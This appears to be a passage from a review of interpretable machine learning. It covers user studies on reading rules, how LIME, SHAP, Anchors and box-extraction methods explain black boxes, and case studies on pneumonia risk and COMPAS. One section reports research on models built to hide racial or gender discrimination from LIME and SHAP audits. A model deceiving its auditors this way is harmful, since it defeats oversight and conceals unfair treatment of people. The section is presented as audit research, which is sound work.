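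The results for accuracy differed from those for response time. In Lage and colleagues' experiment, none of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The type of question had more effect. People were less accurate when they had to work out the effect of a changed fact than when they made a recommendation, and in five of the six versions they took 14 to 21 seconds longer. In Narayanan and colleagues' medical version, accuracy fell slightly with more lines but rose with more new concepts, possibly because the harder questions made people concentrate.

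Both research groups told participants to put accuracy before speed, and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. This removed some people who were rushing to get paid, but probably also some who found the rules confusing. In the later experiment, more than half of those recruited were not included in the analysis. The results therefore show what slows people who can already read a rule set, but provide little evidence about how many people can't.

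The size of a tree has a similar effect. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016), 69 people answered questions about trees that differed in features such as depth and branching. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, a tree's complexity was clearly related to how hard it was to use.

### Seven plus or minus two

The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Rudin cites this figure in favour of small models, and Wang uses it to argue for few features. The experiments give little support for a limit of seven.

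A person reading rules from a page doesn't have to remember them all, because they can check one line, forget it and move on. The alien experiments used rule sets of up to ten lines, and longer sets took more time but caused few additional errors. The researchers tested only three lengths in each experiment and fitted a straight line to the times, so they could have missed a sudden change around seven lines. Still, people managed ten lines well enough that seven can't be a strict limit for reading.

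Memory matters when people can't see the rules, and even Miller's limit of seven then seems too high. The smaller trees in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' experiment had at most three questions, yet people did much worse when they had to recall a tree. In the researchers' model of memory, a tree with three questions consists of 16 items: three features, three thresholds, six branches and four predictions. Counting only the questions would suggest that the tree fits easily within Miller's limit.

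The size of an item also depends on what a person knows, so counting a rule's conditions misses differences between readers. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are nine items to some readers but three to anyone who recognises the names of the American agencies. An experienced loan officer might remember "low debt, steady job" as one familiar type of borrower, while a new applicant sees two conditions and two unfamiliar numbers.

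A limit on model size can still make sense, since every additional line takes time. But the bank would have to choose the limit by testing its own staff, and it would probably be different for someone who checks applications using a printed sheet and someone who has to remember the rules during a phone call.

### Why longer rules can be more convincing

The experiments so far measure comprehension, or whether people can apply a model correctly. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted to know whether shorter rules are more plausible, meaning that people more readily accept them as good explanations.

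Participants saw pairs of rules that made the same prediction and covered similar numbers of cases. In the mushroom data, for example, the rule "IF the odour is foul, THEN the mushroom is poisonous" covers 2,160 mushrooms, all of them poisonous. Another rule requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and covers 2,192 mushrooms, also all poisonous. The two rules are about equally good by the usual measures, but the second has five conditions instead of one.

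In the main experiment, 258 people gave 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs, using a five-point scale from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other. The table shows the correlation between length and preference, where 0 means no relationship and a positive number means that people preferred longer rules:

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 |
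| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 0.05 |
| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 |

The first two correlations were statistically significant and the others were not. People therefore never showed a clear preference for shorter rules, and on two subjects they tended to prefer longer ones. The strongest effect comes from only ten pairs, so it may depend on the particular mushrooms described.

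One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a bright woman who had campaigned on social issues as a student. Asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". The first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The added detail made the description resemble Linda more, and people seem to have judged probability by resemblance. An extra condition in a rule could have the same effect.

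Another possibility is that people misunderstand "and". In "she invited friends and colleagues", the word adds two groups together, but in a rule it keeps only the cases that meet both conditions. Fürnkranz and colleagues ran the experiment again with test questions that required the second meaning. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities, where the correlation fell to −0.03, but remained for mushrooms, where the correlation was 0.28.

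With the added questions about "and", the share of people who failed that experiment's entry test rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Every rule with more than one condition depends on that word, so it may be wrong to assume that the public can read rules without instruction. The higher failure rates also made the second group more select, which may account for some of the change in preferences.

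People also paid too little attention to how much data supported a rule. In another experiment, participants saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One rule was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and another for 29 of 55, or 53%. The second percentage is far less certain because the sample is smaller. Participants' preferences correlated with the percentage (0.24) but showed no significant relationship with the number of films.

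A single condition that seemed relevant could make a whole rule more convincing, and longer rules have more chances to include one. Fürnkranz and colleagues also suggested that people might favour rules with familiar names in them, but found no clear evidence of this when they measured familiarity by links between Wikipedia pages.

People's knowledge of a topic also affects which models they find understandable. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which 100 students found larger models more understandable when the topic was labour agreements, which they were expected to know about, but preferred smaller ones for prescribing contact lenses. In a 1993 study, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred an explanation that listed the evidence from every feature for and against a diagnosis.

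The experts may have had a good reason to prefer longer rules. If several symptoms usually occur together, a short rule needs only one of them to identify the disease, but a doctor expects to see the others. A longer rule can then describe the disease better without predicting it better. The same preference is a drawback at a bank, where staff might accept a rule with five conditions because it sounds thorough, even though it covers the same people as a rule with one.

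### From understanding to decisions

Predicting a model's output is useful only if it helps people decide when to follow the model. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with models that predict house prices. In an early version of the work, people found it harder to predict the output of a black box, or of a model with a long explanation, even after seeing many examples.

In the version published in 2021, people who saw a clear model with few features were again better at predicting its output. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and they were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information distracted them. The models were weighted sums, so the result may not apply to short rules, where an absurd threshold could be easier to notice than an absurd weight.

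People tend to decide better when they see an AI system's prediction, but experiments with real data have not conclusively shown that adding an explanation improves their decisions further. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical advice systems in which very detailed explanations made users trust the system more but also rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, avoided this overreliance but reduced trust.

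*How do I fool you?* (2019) tested misleading explanations of a black box on experts in the field and found that the explanations could manipulate even experts' trust in the model. Showing people an inherently interpretable model itself avoids this particular deception, but they can still trust a bad model because its rules sound reasonable.

More encouragingly, clinicians who reviewed rules for taking children off ventilators correctly doubted a prediction based on unrepresentative data. But they were judging groups of patients without time pressure, and nobody tested whether they would also have spotted the problem while deciding about one child.

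*Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* describes a study closer to medical practice, in which participants rated how useful and understandable they found three ways of presenting the risks of radiotherapy for breast cancer. One version showed the rules that applied to the patient, another showed a chart of the contributing factors, and a third listed each factor with a percentage. Such ratings can help a hospital choose a display, but they can't show whether a doctor or patient would make a better treatment decision after reading it.

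## Tests of explanations added to black boxes

A bank that keeps its random forest can still give applicants reasons for its decisions by running a second program on the trained model. Most such programs only need to send cases to the model and collect its predictions, so the same program works on a random forest, a neural network or another company's secret formula. But people who rely on the result have to trust the explanation as well as the model.

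### Three ways to explain one prediction

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a simple model to the black box's predictions near one case. For the applicant with an income of 42,000 and debts of 30%, it works roughly like this:

1. Make several thousand variants of the applicant by changing some of the features.
2. Run the forest on every variant.
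3. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the applicant and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A variant at distance σ counts 37% as much as an exact copy of the applicant, and one at distance 2σ counts 2%.
4. Find the weighted sum of a few features that best matches the forest's predictions, giving more importance to the variants that count more.

The bank might learn that low debt helped this applicant most and that the missed payment hurt a little. Producing such an explanation took a laptop less than three seconds with 5,000 variants and a forest of 1,000 trees. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's predictions change irregularly even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that describes them faithfully.

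SHAP divides a prediction among the features. Suppose a forest uses only income and debt, and gives these probabilities of repayment to four equally large groups:

| | Debt at most 35% | Debt above 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Income at least 30,000 | 80% | 50% |
| Income below 30,000 | 40% | 30% |

The average is 50% and the applicant gets 80%, so SHAP divides 30 points between income and debt. The average for people with high incomes is 65%, so if the program counts income first, income adds 15 points and debt adds the other 15. The average for people with low debt is 60%, so if the program counts debt first, debt adds 10 points and income adds 20. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 17.5 points to income and 12.5 to debt.

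Lundberg and Lee proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that only one way of dividing the points meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. Because 20 features can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, programs usually estimate the shares.

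SHAP also needs a way to leave a feature out, and the choice can change the explanation. Suppose a forest gives a score of 80% to people with high incomes and 40% to everyone else, and ignores job tenure. Half the applicants have high incomes, and in the bank's records they are also the only ones with long tenure. If the program averages over people like those in the records, long tenure reveals a high income, so tenure gets 10 of the 20 points between the applicant's score and the 60% average, even though the forest never uses it. If the program combines incomes and tenures freely, tenure gets nothing, but the program has to run the forest on kinds of people who aren't in the records. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the first way and use the second as an approximation.

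*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with a rule instead of a list of weights. The case must satisfy the rule, called an anchor, and the prediction must stay the same at least 95% of the time when everything the rule doesn't fix is changed at random. The search adds one condition at a time, keeps the ten most promising candidates, and prefers the anchor that applies to the most cases.

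One test of anchors used a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted whether loans from the website Lending Club would go bad. One anchor was "IF the credit score is at most 649, THEN predict a bad loan". Another predicted a good loan for credit scores between 649 and 699 and loan amounts between $5,400 and $10,000, which is a box on two features. Anchors can get long for cases near the boundary between classes. For one man with a predicted 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions and would apply to very few other people.

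### Covering a black box with boxes

Anchors produces a box for one case, while hypercube-based extraction tries to cover a model's whole feature space. Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a unified model for symbolic knowledge extraction with hypercube-based methods*, describe two such methods:

- ITER starts from one or more tiny boxes. It repeatedly expands a box in one direction, choosing the expansion into the region where the black box's predictions are most similar to those already inside.
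- GridEx starts with the whole space and cuts it into a grid. It discards cells without training cases, keeps cells where the predictions are similar enough, and cuts up the rest again. It also merges neighbouring cells with similar predictions to keep the number of rules down.

Both then give each box a prediction, such as the black box's most common answer inside it, and write the box as a rule.

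Sabbatini and colleagues tested the methods on the iris flowers. Their black box was a nearest-neighbour model that classified 97% of 75 test flowers correctly. GridEx described it with three boxes, each restricting only petal length:

- 0.8 to 2.2 cm: *setosa*
- 2.6 to 4.8 cm: *versicolor*
- 4.8 to 6.9 cm: *virginica*

These rules matched the black box on 97% of the test flowers and named the right species for 94%. With the worst settings, GridEx produced 11 rules that matched only 69% of the black box's predictions. Sabbatini and colleagues chose the best settings by comparing these scores, so the 97% is probably a little too high.

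The three boxes could also replace the nearest-neighbour model, with about two extra mistakes among the 75 flowers. A reader who followed them would then always know how the classifier had reached its answer, even when that answer was wrong. If the nearest-neighbour model continues to make the predictions, the boxes only describe it, and they misstate its prediction for about two flowers.

A description can also leave cases out. None of the three rules covers a petal of 2.4 cm, although the black box would still predict a species. In *Achieving Complete Coverage with Hypercube-Based Symbolic Knowledge-Extraction Techniques*, Sabbatini and Calegari (2024) ran ITER on a random forest that predicts a power plant's output. One group of settings produced four boxes that covered only 58% of the test cases, while another covered 93% but needed 13 boxes.

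Their remedy is to assign each uncovered case to the nearest box. For the version with four boxes, this gave an R² of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.31 when every uncovered case got the same default prediction. The nearest box can give a good prediction, but its rule isn't a valid reason for that prediction because the case doesn't satisfy it.

### The argument from fidelity

Rudin objects to adding explanations to black boxes. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, a bank could use the explanation and discard the model. So any explanation the bank needs in addition to its model must be wrong in some cases, like a surrogate tree that matches a random forest for only 90% of applicants. Rudin concludes that people cannot fully trust such an explanation, and so cannot trust the black box either.

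The bank has both models, so it can deal with part of this problem by comparing their predictions for each applicant and withholding the explanation when they differ. This check won't catch an explanation that gives the right prediction for the wrong reason.

Rudin thinks a linear model misrepresented COMPAS, the tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest. Journalists at ProPublica fitted the model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after they allowed for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear, so the apparent effect of race could have come from fitting the effect of age badly. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

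The argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations of the whole model. A partial explanation can be entirely true. For example, a forest might predict default for everyone with three or more missed payments, whatever their other features. That statement would fully explain many refusals, but the bank couldn't use it alone to decide every application. Abductive explanations are true in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the entire model. They required only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained.

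People then need to know where a partial explanation stops applying. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw one or two explanations from LIME or Anchors, then predicted the model's output for new people. They could answer "I don't know". The table shows how often they made a prediction, and how often those predictions were right:

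| Task and explanations seen | Predicted, LIME | Predicted, Anchors | Right, LIME | Right, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 89.2% | 43.1% | 68.3% | 100% |
| Income, two | 78.5% | 62.3% | 89.9% | 87.4% |
| Re-arrest, one | 55.4% | 24.6% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Re-arrest, two | 63.1% | 45.4% | 72.9% | 95.8% |

Students with anchors predicted less often because they could see when a rule didn't apply. After one explanation of the income model, they made no mistakes, while those with LIME got about 28% of all the cases wrong. But the LIME group got more cases right, about 61% compared with 43%, because they attempted twice as many. Two of the four comparisons showed almost no difference in accuracy. Anchors for opposite predictions also sometimes overlap, which makes knowing where a rule applies less useful.

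Müller, Toborek and colleagues give a different defence in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*. They treat a description of a black box as a scientific theory. People can accept and use it as long as it fits the observations, and they revise it when it fails. Their program, CoBoT, builds such a theory out of boxes. For each case, it uses a method such as LIME to pick the features that most affected the network's prediction, and draws boxes using only those features. When a new case falls in a box with the wrong prediction, the program splits that box and rebuilds it.

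The features are restricted because two models can make the same predictions in different ways. On data about abalone, a kind of shellfish, 13 boxes with up to four features each matched a neural network's predictions on 98% of test cases. The network was right only 64% of the time, so the boxes accurately described a poor model.

CoBoT's boxes can't replace the network, because finding out which boxes apply to a new case requires running the network and LIME on it. How the theory explains the network's predictions also depends on the method that picks the features. On breast cancer data, LIME found no feature that supported the prediction in 56% of cases, so CoBoT had nothing to build boxes from. When Integrated Gradients picked the features instead, CoBoT matched 98% of the network's predictions.

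### Explanations that disagree

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME picks the right features by running it on models whose workings they already knew. They trained decision trees and linear models to classify book and DVD reviews, using at most ten words for any one review. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the words the models had used. This is good evidence that the method can work, but these models were simple enough to understand without it.

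Nobody has a list of the right features for a large neural network, so people often compare several explanation methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One had seen two methods disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against a loan refusal.

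Krishna and colleagues measured how much explanation methods disagree. Suppose one method ranks income, debt and job tenure as the top three features, while another ranks debt, missed payments and income. The lists share two of their three features, so their feature agreement is 2/3. No feature has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 0. The researchers used measures like these to compare six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed on both simple and complex models.

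Researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose the bank approves anyone with an income of at least 30,000 and debts of at most 35%, and an applicant has an income of 60,000 and debts of 10%. Small changes to either number don't affect the decision, so LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives both features a weight of zero. SHAP compares the applicant with everyone else and gives both features credit for the approval. The results differ because the methods measure different things. Opposite signs, as in the bankruptcy example, can arise in the same way, but a loan officer who sees two charts with no explanation of what each one measures can't tell which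 to use.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training a neural network. This could spare people some confusing results, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Models built to deceive

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) tested in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* whether a dishonest company could hide discrimination from these methods. They used data on 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For each dataset, they built a model that based its real decisions entirely on race or gender. Standard versions of both methods did not flag race or gender as important for any test case.

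LIME and SHAP explain a model using its predictions for artificial cases, which can differ from how it treats real people. Slack and colleagues designed their models to exploit this difference. Their result shows that an auditor can't rely on LIME or SHAP alone to clear a model if its owner has a reason to cheat. It doesn't measure how often the methods would miss discrimination in an honestly built model. Researchers are working on defences, such as the one in *SHLIME* (2025).

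An auditor with real records could have detected the bias in the model for defendants more easily by tabulating its predictions by race, because it gave nearly every Black defendant one prediction and nearly everyone else the other. Reading a published decision list would also have worked, provided the list named race directly rather than something closely related, such as a postcode.

### What an explanation leaves open

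Even an honest, correctly calculated explanation may reveal little about what the model would do in other cases. The SHAP example can show why. Compare the forest from that example with a second one:

| Applicants | First forest | Second forest |
|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 80% | 80% |
| High income, high debt | 50% | 60% |
| Low income, low debt | 40% | 50% |
| Low income, high debt | 30% | 10% |

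Both forests average 50%, and both give the applicant 80%. The SHAP values are also identical, with 17.5 points for income and 12.5 for debt. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with at least a 55% chance of repaying, and the applicant wants to know whether they could take on more debt. If their debts rose above 35%, the bank would turn them down if it used the first forest but still approve them if it used the second. The applicant can't tell from the SHAP values which forest the bank uses.

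Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that methods that score features often fail as tests of how a model behaves. Their proof covers general settings, not just examples chosen to show the problem.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine when an explanation narrows down which model the bank could be using. Learning the prediction for one applicant rules out some models, and learning the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative only if the remaining models form a less complex family, as measured by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a family of models can fit random labels.

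By this standard, many popular explanations are uninformative unless the recipient already knows that the model is simple in some way:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP or Anchors | any decision tree | a shallow decision tree |
| Gradient (how fast the output changes with each feature) | any smooth function | a function with low slopes and little curvature |
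| Counterfactual | any smooth function | a function whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate |

The result for gradients is the easiest to understand. A gradient gives the model's slope at a single point, and a smooth function can have any slope there and a very different one nearby. Without a limit on how quickly the slope can change, the gradient for one applicant can't be used to predict the model's output for another whose debts are even slightly different.

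This supports Rudin to some extent, because a shallow tree is also a model that people can read without SHAP. But a model that is simple in this sense isn't always readable. Günther and colleagues' results allow informative explanations of a neural network whose output changes gently, even though it may have millions of weights. They suggest that developers publish a limit on how fast the output can change, or give explanations that hold for a whole region around the case. They doubt that current local explanations are good enough for audits or would satisfy legal demands without additions like these.

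Their standard may be stricter than an applicant needs. If the bank truthfully tells someone that debts of 34% would have got them the loan, that person can act on it, even if it reveals nothing about the rest of the model. The proofs also cover every model in a family, including ones that training might never produce.

### Faults that explanations helped to find

Post-hoc methods have a better record at finding faults. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted messages from internet newsgroups into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the model's accuracy was 57.3%, barely better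 than guessing.

A second version, trained after people had removed many of these misleading words, scored lower on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Someone who compared only the newsgroup scores would have picked the wrong model. People without machine learning expertise usually picked the right one after seeing explanations of both.

Other participants used explanations to mark words that the first model should ignore. New participants then marked more words for each retrained model. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total for each final model, the models did much better on the web pages. The participants had never seen those pages, so they weren't choosing words to suit the test.

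In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty model to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so the model learned to detect snow. They showed 10 of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible reason for its answers. After they saw which parts of each photograph had influenced the model, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no comparison group, so some students might have changed their minds because they looked at the photographs twice, but an increase from 12 to 25 is large.

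Anchors has exposed faults that nobody planted. For boosted trees that predicted re-arrest, one anchor's conditions included being male and Black, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair. For a system that answers questions about photographs, another anchor was the single word "What". Given one picture of a dog, the system answered "dog" to almost any question that began with that word, including "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

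An explanation doesn't have to be very reliable to help find a fault, because developers can check what it suggests. They can remove the word "Posting" from the training data and retrain the model, or test it on a photo of a husky in snow. If the explanation was wrong, they have lost only a little time. Relying on an explanation as proof that a model has no fault is much riskier, because people may then stop looking for one.

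A readable model could have exposed some of these faults without a second program to explain it. A short list of word rules for the newsgroups might well have included "Posting". But the wolf model worked from a neural network's internal measurements of each photograph, so printing its weights would not have shown that it relied on snow.

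## Rule models and black boxes in hospitals, courts and lending

Most of the evidence so far comes from benchmarks and experiments, but people who argue about interpretable models also rely on a handful of cases from hospitals, courts, banks and public utilities. A case can show that something is possible, such as a doctor noticing a dangerous rule by reading it, but not how often it happens. Advocates of one kind of model chose most of these cases, few of which include a comparison group.

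### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model using the records of 14,199 adults in 78 American hospitals. About 11% of these patients died. The models learned from the records of 9,847 patients and made predictions for the other 4,352.

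One of the eight was a rule learner, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. A typical rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up their strengths. The researchers also told it how much worse it was to call a patient who died "low risk" than to call a survivor "high risk", and this ratio changed the results enormously:

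| Cost ratio | Patients called low risk | Deaths among them | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 422 (9.8%) | 89.9% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 88 (3.0%) | 73.6% |
| 30 | 34.9% | 15 (1.0%) | 44.6% |
| 80 | 6.6% | 1 (0.3%) | 16.9% |

The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group. The model that achieved this misclassified more than half of all patients, nearly always by overestimating their risk.

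All eight kinds of model had similar error rates. Among the patients each model predicted would survive, the share who died differed by at most one percentage point between models. The rule models were long, with between 90 and 427 rules and an average of 475 conditions, while the neural network had about 600 weights. The smallest model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, with ten parameters.

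Neither of these papers mentions the rule that made the project famous. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, described it later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The program had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. But the project's purpose was to help decide which patients to treat at home, and sending asthma patients home would have deprived them of the care that kept their death rate low.

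The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk. They decided to go ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but someone could change its weight for asthma directly.

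The explanation for the pattern is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. The doctors in Caruana (2017), *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, say only that intensive treatment was probably the reason, and suggest that people with asthma may also seek help sooner. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* found a similar pattern in women with chronic obstructive lung disease. Those who also had asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia in hospital, perhaps because they arrived less seriously ill.

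### What the safer choice cost

Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and that the difference on the other was about 0.02. The first pair of figures matches a later study of 2,287 patients, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. Its models predicted death, severe complications or certain emergency admissions to intensive care. The best network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. A set of 35 rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network, so choosing the rules would have reduced accuracy very little. Logistic regression had reached 0.828 with fewer training cases, so a problem with how it selected its variables may explain part of the gap between it and the network.

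In the 2005 study, Cooper, Caruana and colleagues nevertheless argued for using the most accurate model available. Doctors had admitted 59.2% of the 686 test patients, while the network recommended admitting 42.6%. The researchers estimated that emergency departments across the United States would have saved about $1.5 billion a year by following the network's recommendations. Five of the 394 patients it recommended treating at home had a bad outcome, as did five of the 280 whom doctors treated at home.

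This estimate assumes that patients who did well in hospital would have done equally well at home. Of the 394 patients, 132 had been in hospital, so nobody knows how they would have fared at home. The asthma pattern is a reason to doubt the assumption. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and call their results preliminary.

Reading the rules didn't reveal every problem. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on the original 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again, but also lower risks for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. According to Caruana, the rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain, so anyone who used its rules to guess what the network had learned would have missed the chest pain pattern.

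Caruana recommends keeping such features in the data and editing the finished model, because the right edit depends on the model's purpose. An insurer forecasting deaths under normal care should keep the asthma pattern, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should remove it.

The case is strong evidence that reading a model can reveal a dangerous pattern that testing it on more data of the same kind would miss. The test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care, so the pattern made the models look more accurate. But nobody used the network to treat patients, so the case doesn't show how much harm the network would have done.

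### A pneumonia score in clinical use

Doctors adopted a readable model for the same decision. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) introduced what became the Pneumonia Severity Index, which was developed from data on 14,199 inpatients and sorts patients into five risk classes.

Its first step is a box. Patients aged 50 or under go into the lowest class if they have none of five listed diseases and none of five warning signs, such as confusion or very fast breathing. Everyone else gets one point for each year of age, minus 10 for women, plus 30 for cancer, 20 for confusion, and so on. A woman of 70 with cancer and no other risk factors gets 70 − 10 + 30 = 90 points, which puts her in the third class. Asthma does not affect the score.

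Unlike most models in this debate, the score has been tested in a controlled trial. Thomas Marrie and colleagues randomly assigned Canadian hospitals to continue as usual or to follow a treatment plan that included the score. The trial, published in 2000, had 1,743 patients. Hospitals with the plan admitted 31% of low-risk patients, compared with 49% at the others, and their patients did no worse. However, the plan also specified an antibiotic and set criteria for sending patients home, so the score may not account for all of the difference. Other studies, with 6,773 patients in five countries, also found that the score improved care overall. The trial compared the plan with normal practice, not with a black box.

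### COMPAS and a list of three rules

COMPAS, the courts' tool for predicting re-arrest, collects 137 variables through a questionnaire. Rudin compares it with a decision list that CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. IF age is 18 to 20 AND sex is male, THEN predict arrest within two years.
2. ELSE IF age is 21 to 23 AND prior offences are 2 or 3, THEN predict arrest.
3. ELSE IF prior offences are more than 3, THEN predict arrest.
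4. ELSE predict no arrest.

The lists that Angelino and colleagues report from their main experiments have "21 to 22" in the second line, so "23" may be a misprint. Anyone can notice the discrepancy because the list is public.

Angelino and colleagues tested how well rule lists predict whether someone will be arrested again, using data on 6,907 people. On average, the lists were right for 66.5% of them and COMPAS for 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between rounds of testing. Predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right for about 54%.

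The comparison somewhat favours the lists. CORELS learned from data on people in the same county, while COMPAS scored them before anyone knew the outcomes. The researchers also reduced COMPAS's ten risk levels to two, counting 5 or more as a prediction of arrest. Still, there is no sign that the longer questionnaire made COMPAS more accurate. The comparison doesn't show whether courts would make better decisions with the list. Angelino and colleagues present the list as an illustration and warn against basing policy on it, partly because it doesn't account for how harmful different mistakes are.

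### The dispute over race

In 2016, ProPublica journalists who had studied the Broward County records argued that COMPAS was racially biased. Among people not charged with a new crime, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those charged again, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores were fair by a different standard, because a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

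A tool can meet Northpointe's standard and fail ProPublica's. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group will be arrested again, and 300 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of the people who will be arrested again, and 60% of those it flags are arrested again. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who will not be arrested again. In the second it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17%.

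The CORELS lists had similar racial gaps to COMPAS, although none of them used race. The lists predict arrest for young people and those with several offences, and Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. Replacing COMPAS with a short list would therefore have left the disparity in place, but people could have seen which rules caused it and argued about whether courts should use them.

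ProPublica's finding that race mattered to COMPAS scores beyond age and criminal history depended on the assumption that the scores change linearly with age. Rudin and colleagues tested this on people whose current arrest was their first, who should have the lowest score for their age. These lowest scores fell by 0.056 points per year up to about age 33, by 0.032 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that, rather than at a constant rate. After subtracting this curve, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

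This weakens ProPublica's conclusion but doesn't prove the opposite. Rudin and colleagues didn't have the answers to the 22 questions about education, work and drug use that are used to calculate the scores. They call their account of the age effect a conjecture, and only the company can check it.

COMPAS is more secret than complicated. According to its documentation, the score for violent crime is a weighted sum of five quantities: current age, age at first arrest, and subscores for past violence, failure to follow court orders, and education and work. The documentation leaves out the weights and the formulas for the subscores.

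### Mistakes on a long form

Rudin also argues that a long questionnaire invites clerical errors. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n entries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Entries | Number | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS list | 3 | 3.0% |
| One COMPAS risk score | 28 | 24.5% |
| Full COMPAS questionnaire | 137 | 74.8% |

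Rudin assumes, rather than measures, a 1% error rate and writes that more than half of the forms would contain an error. The formula gives about three quarters. But each COMPAS risk score uses only 26 of the questions and two ages, so about a quarter of the scores would involve an error.

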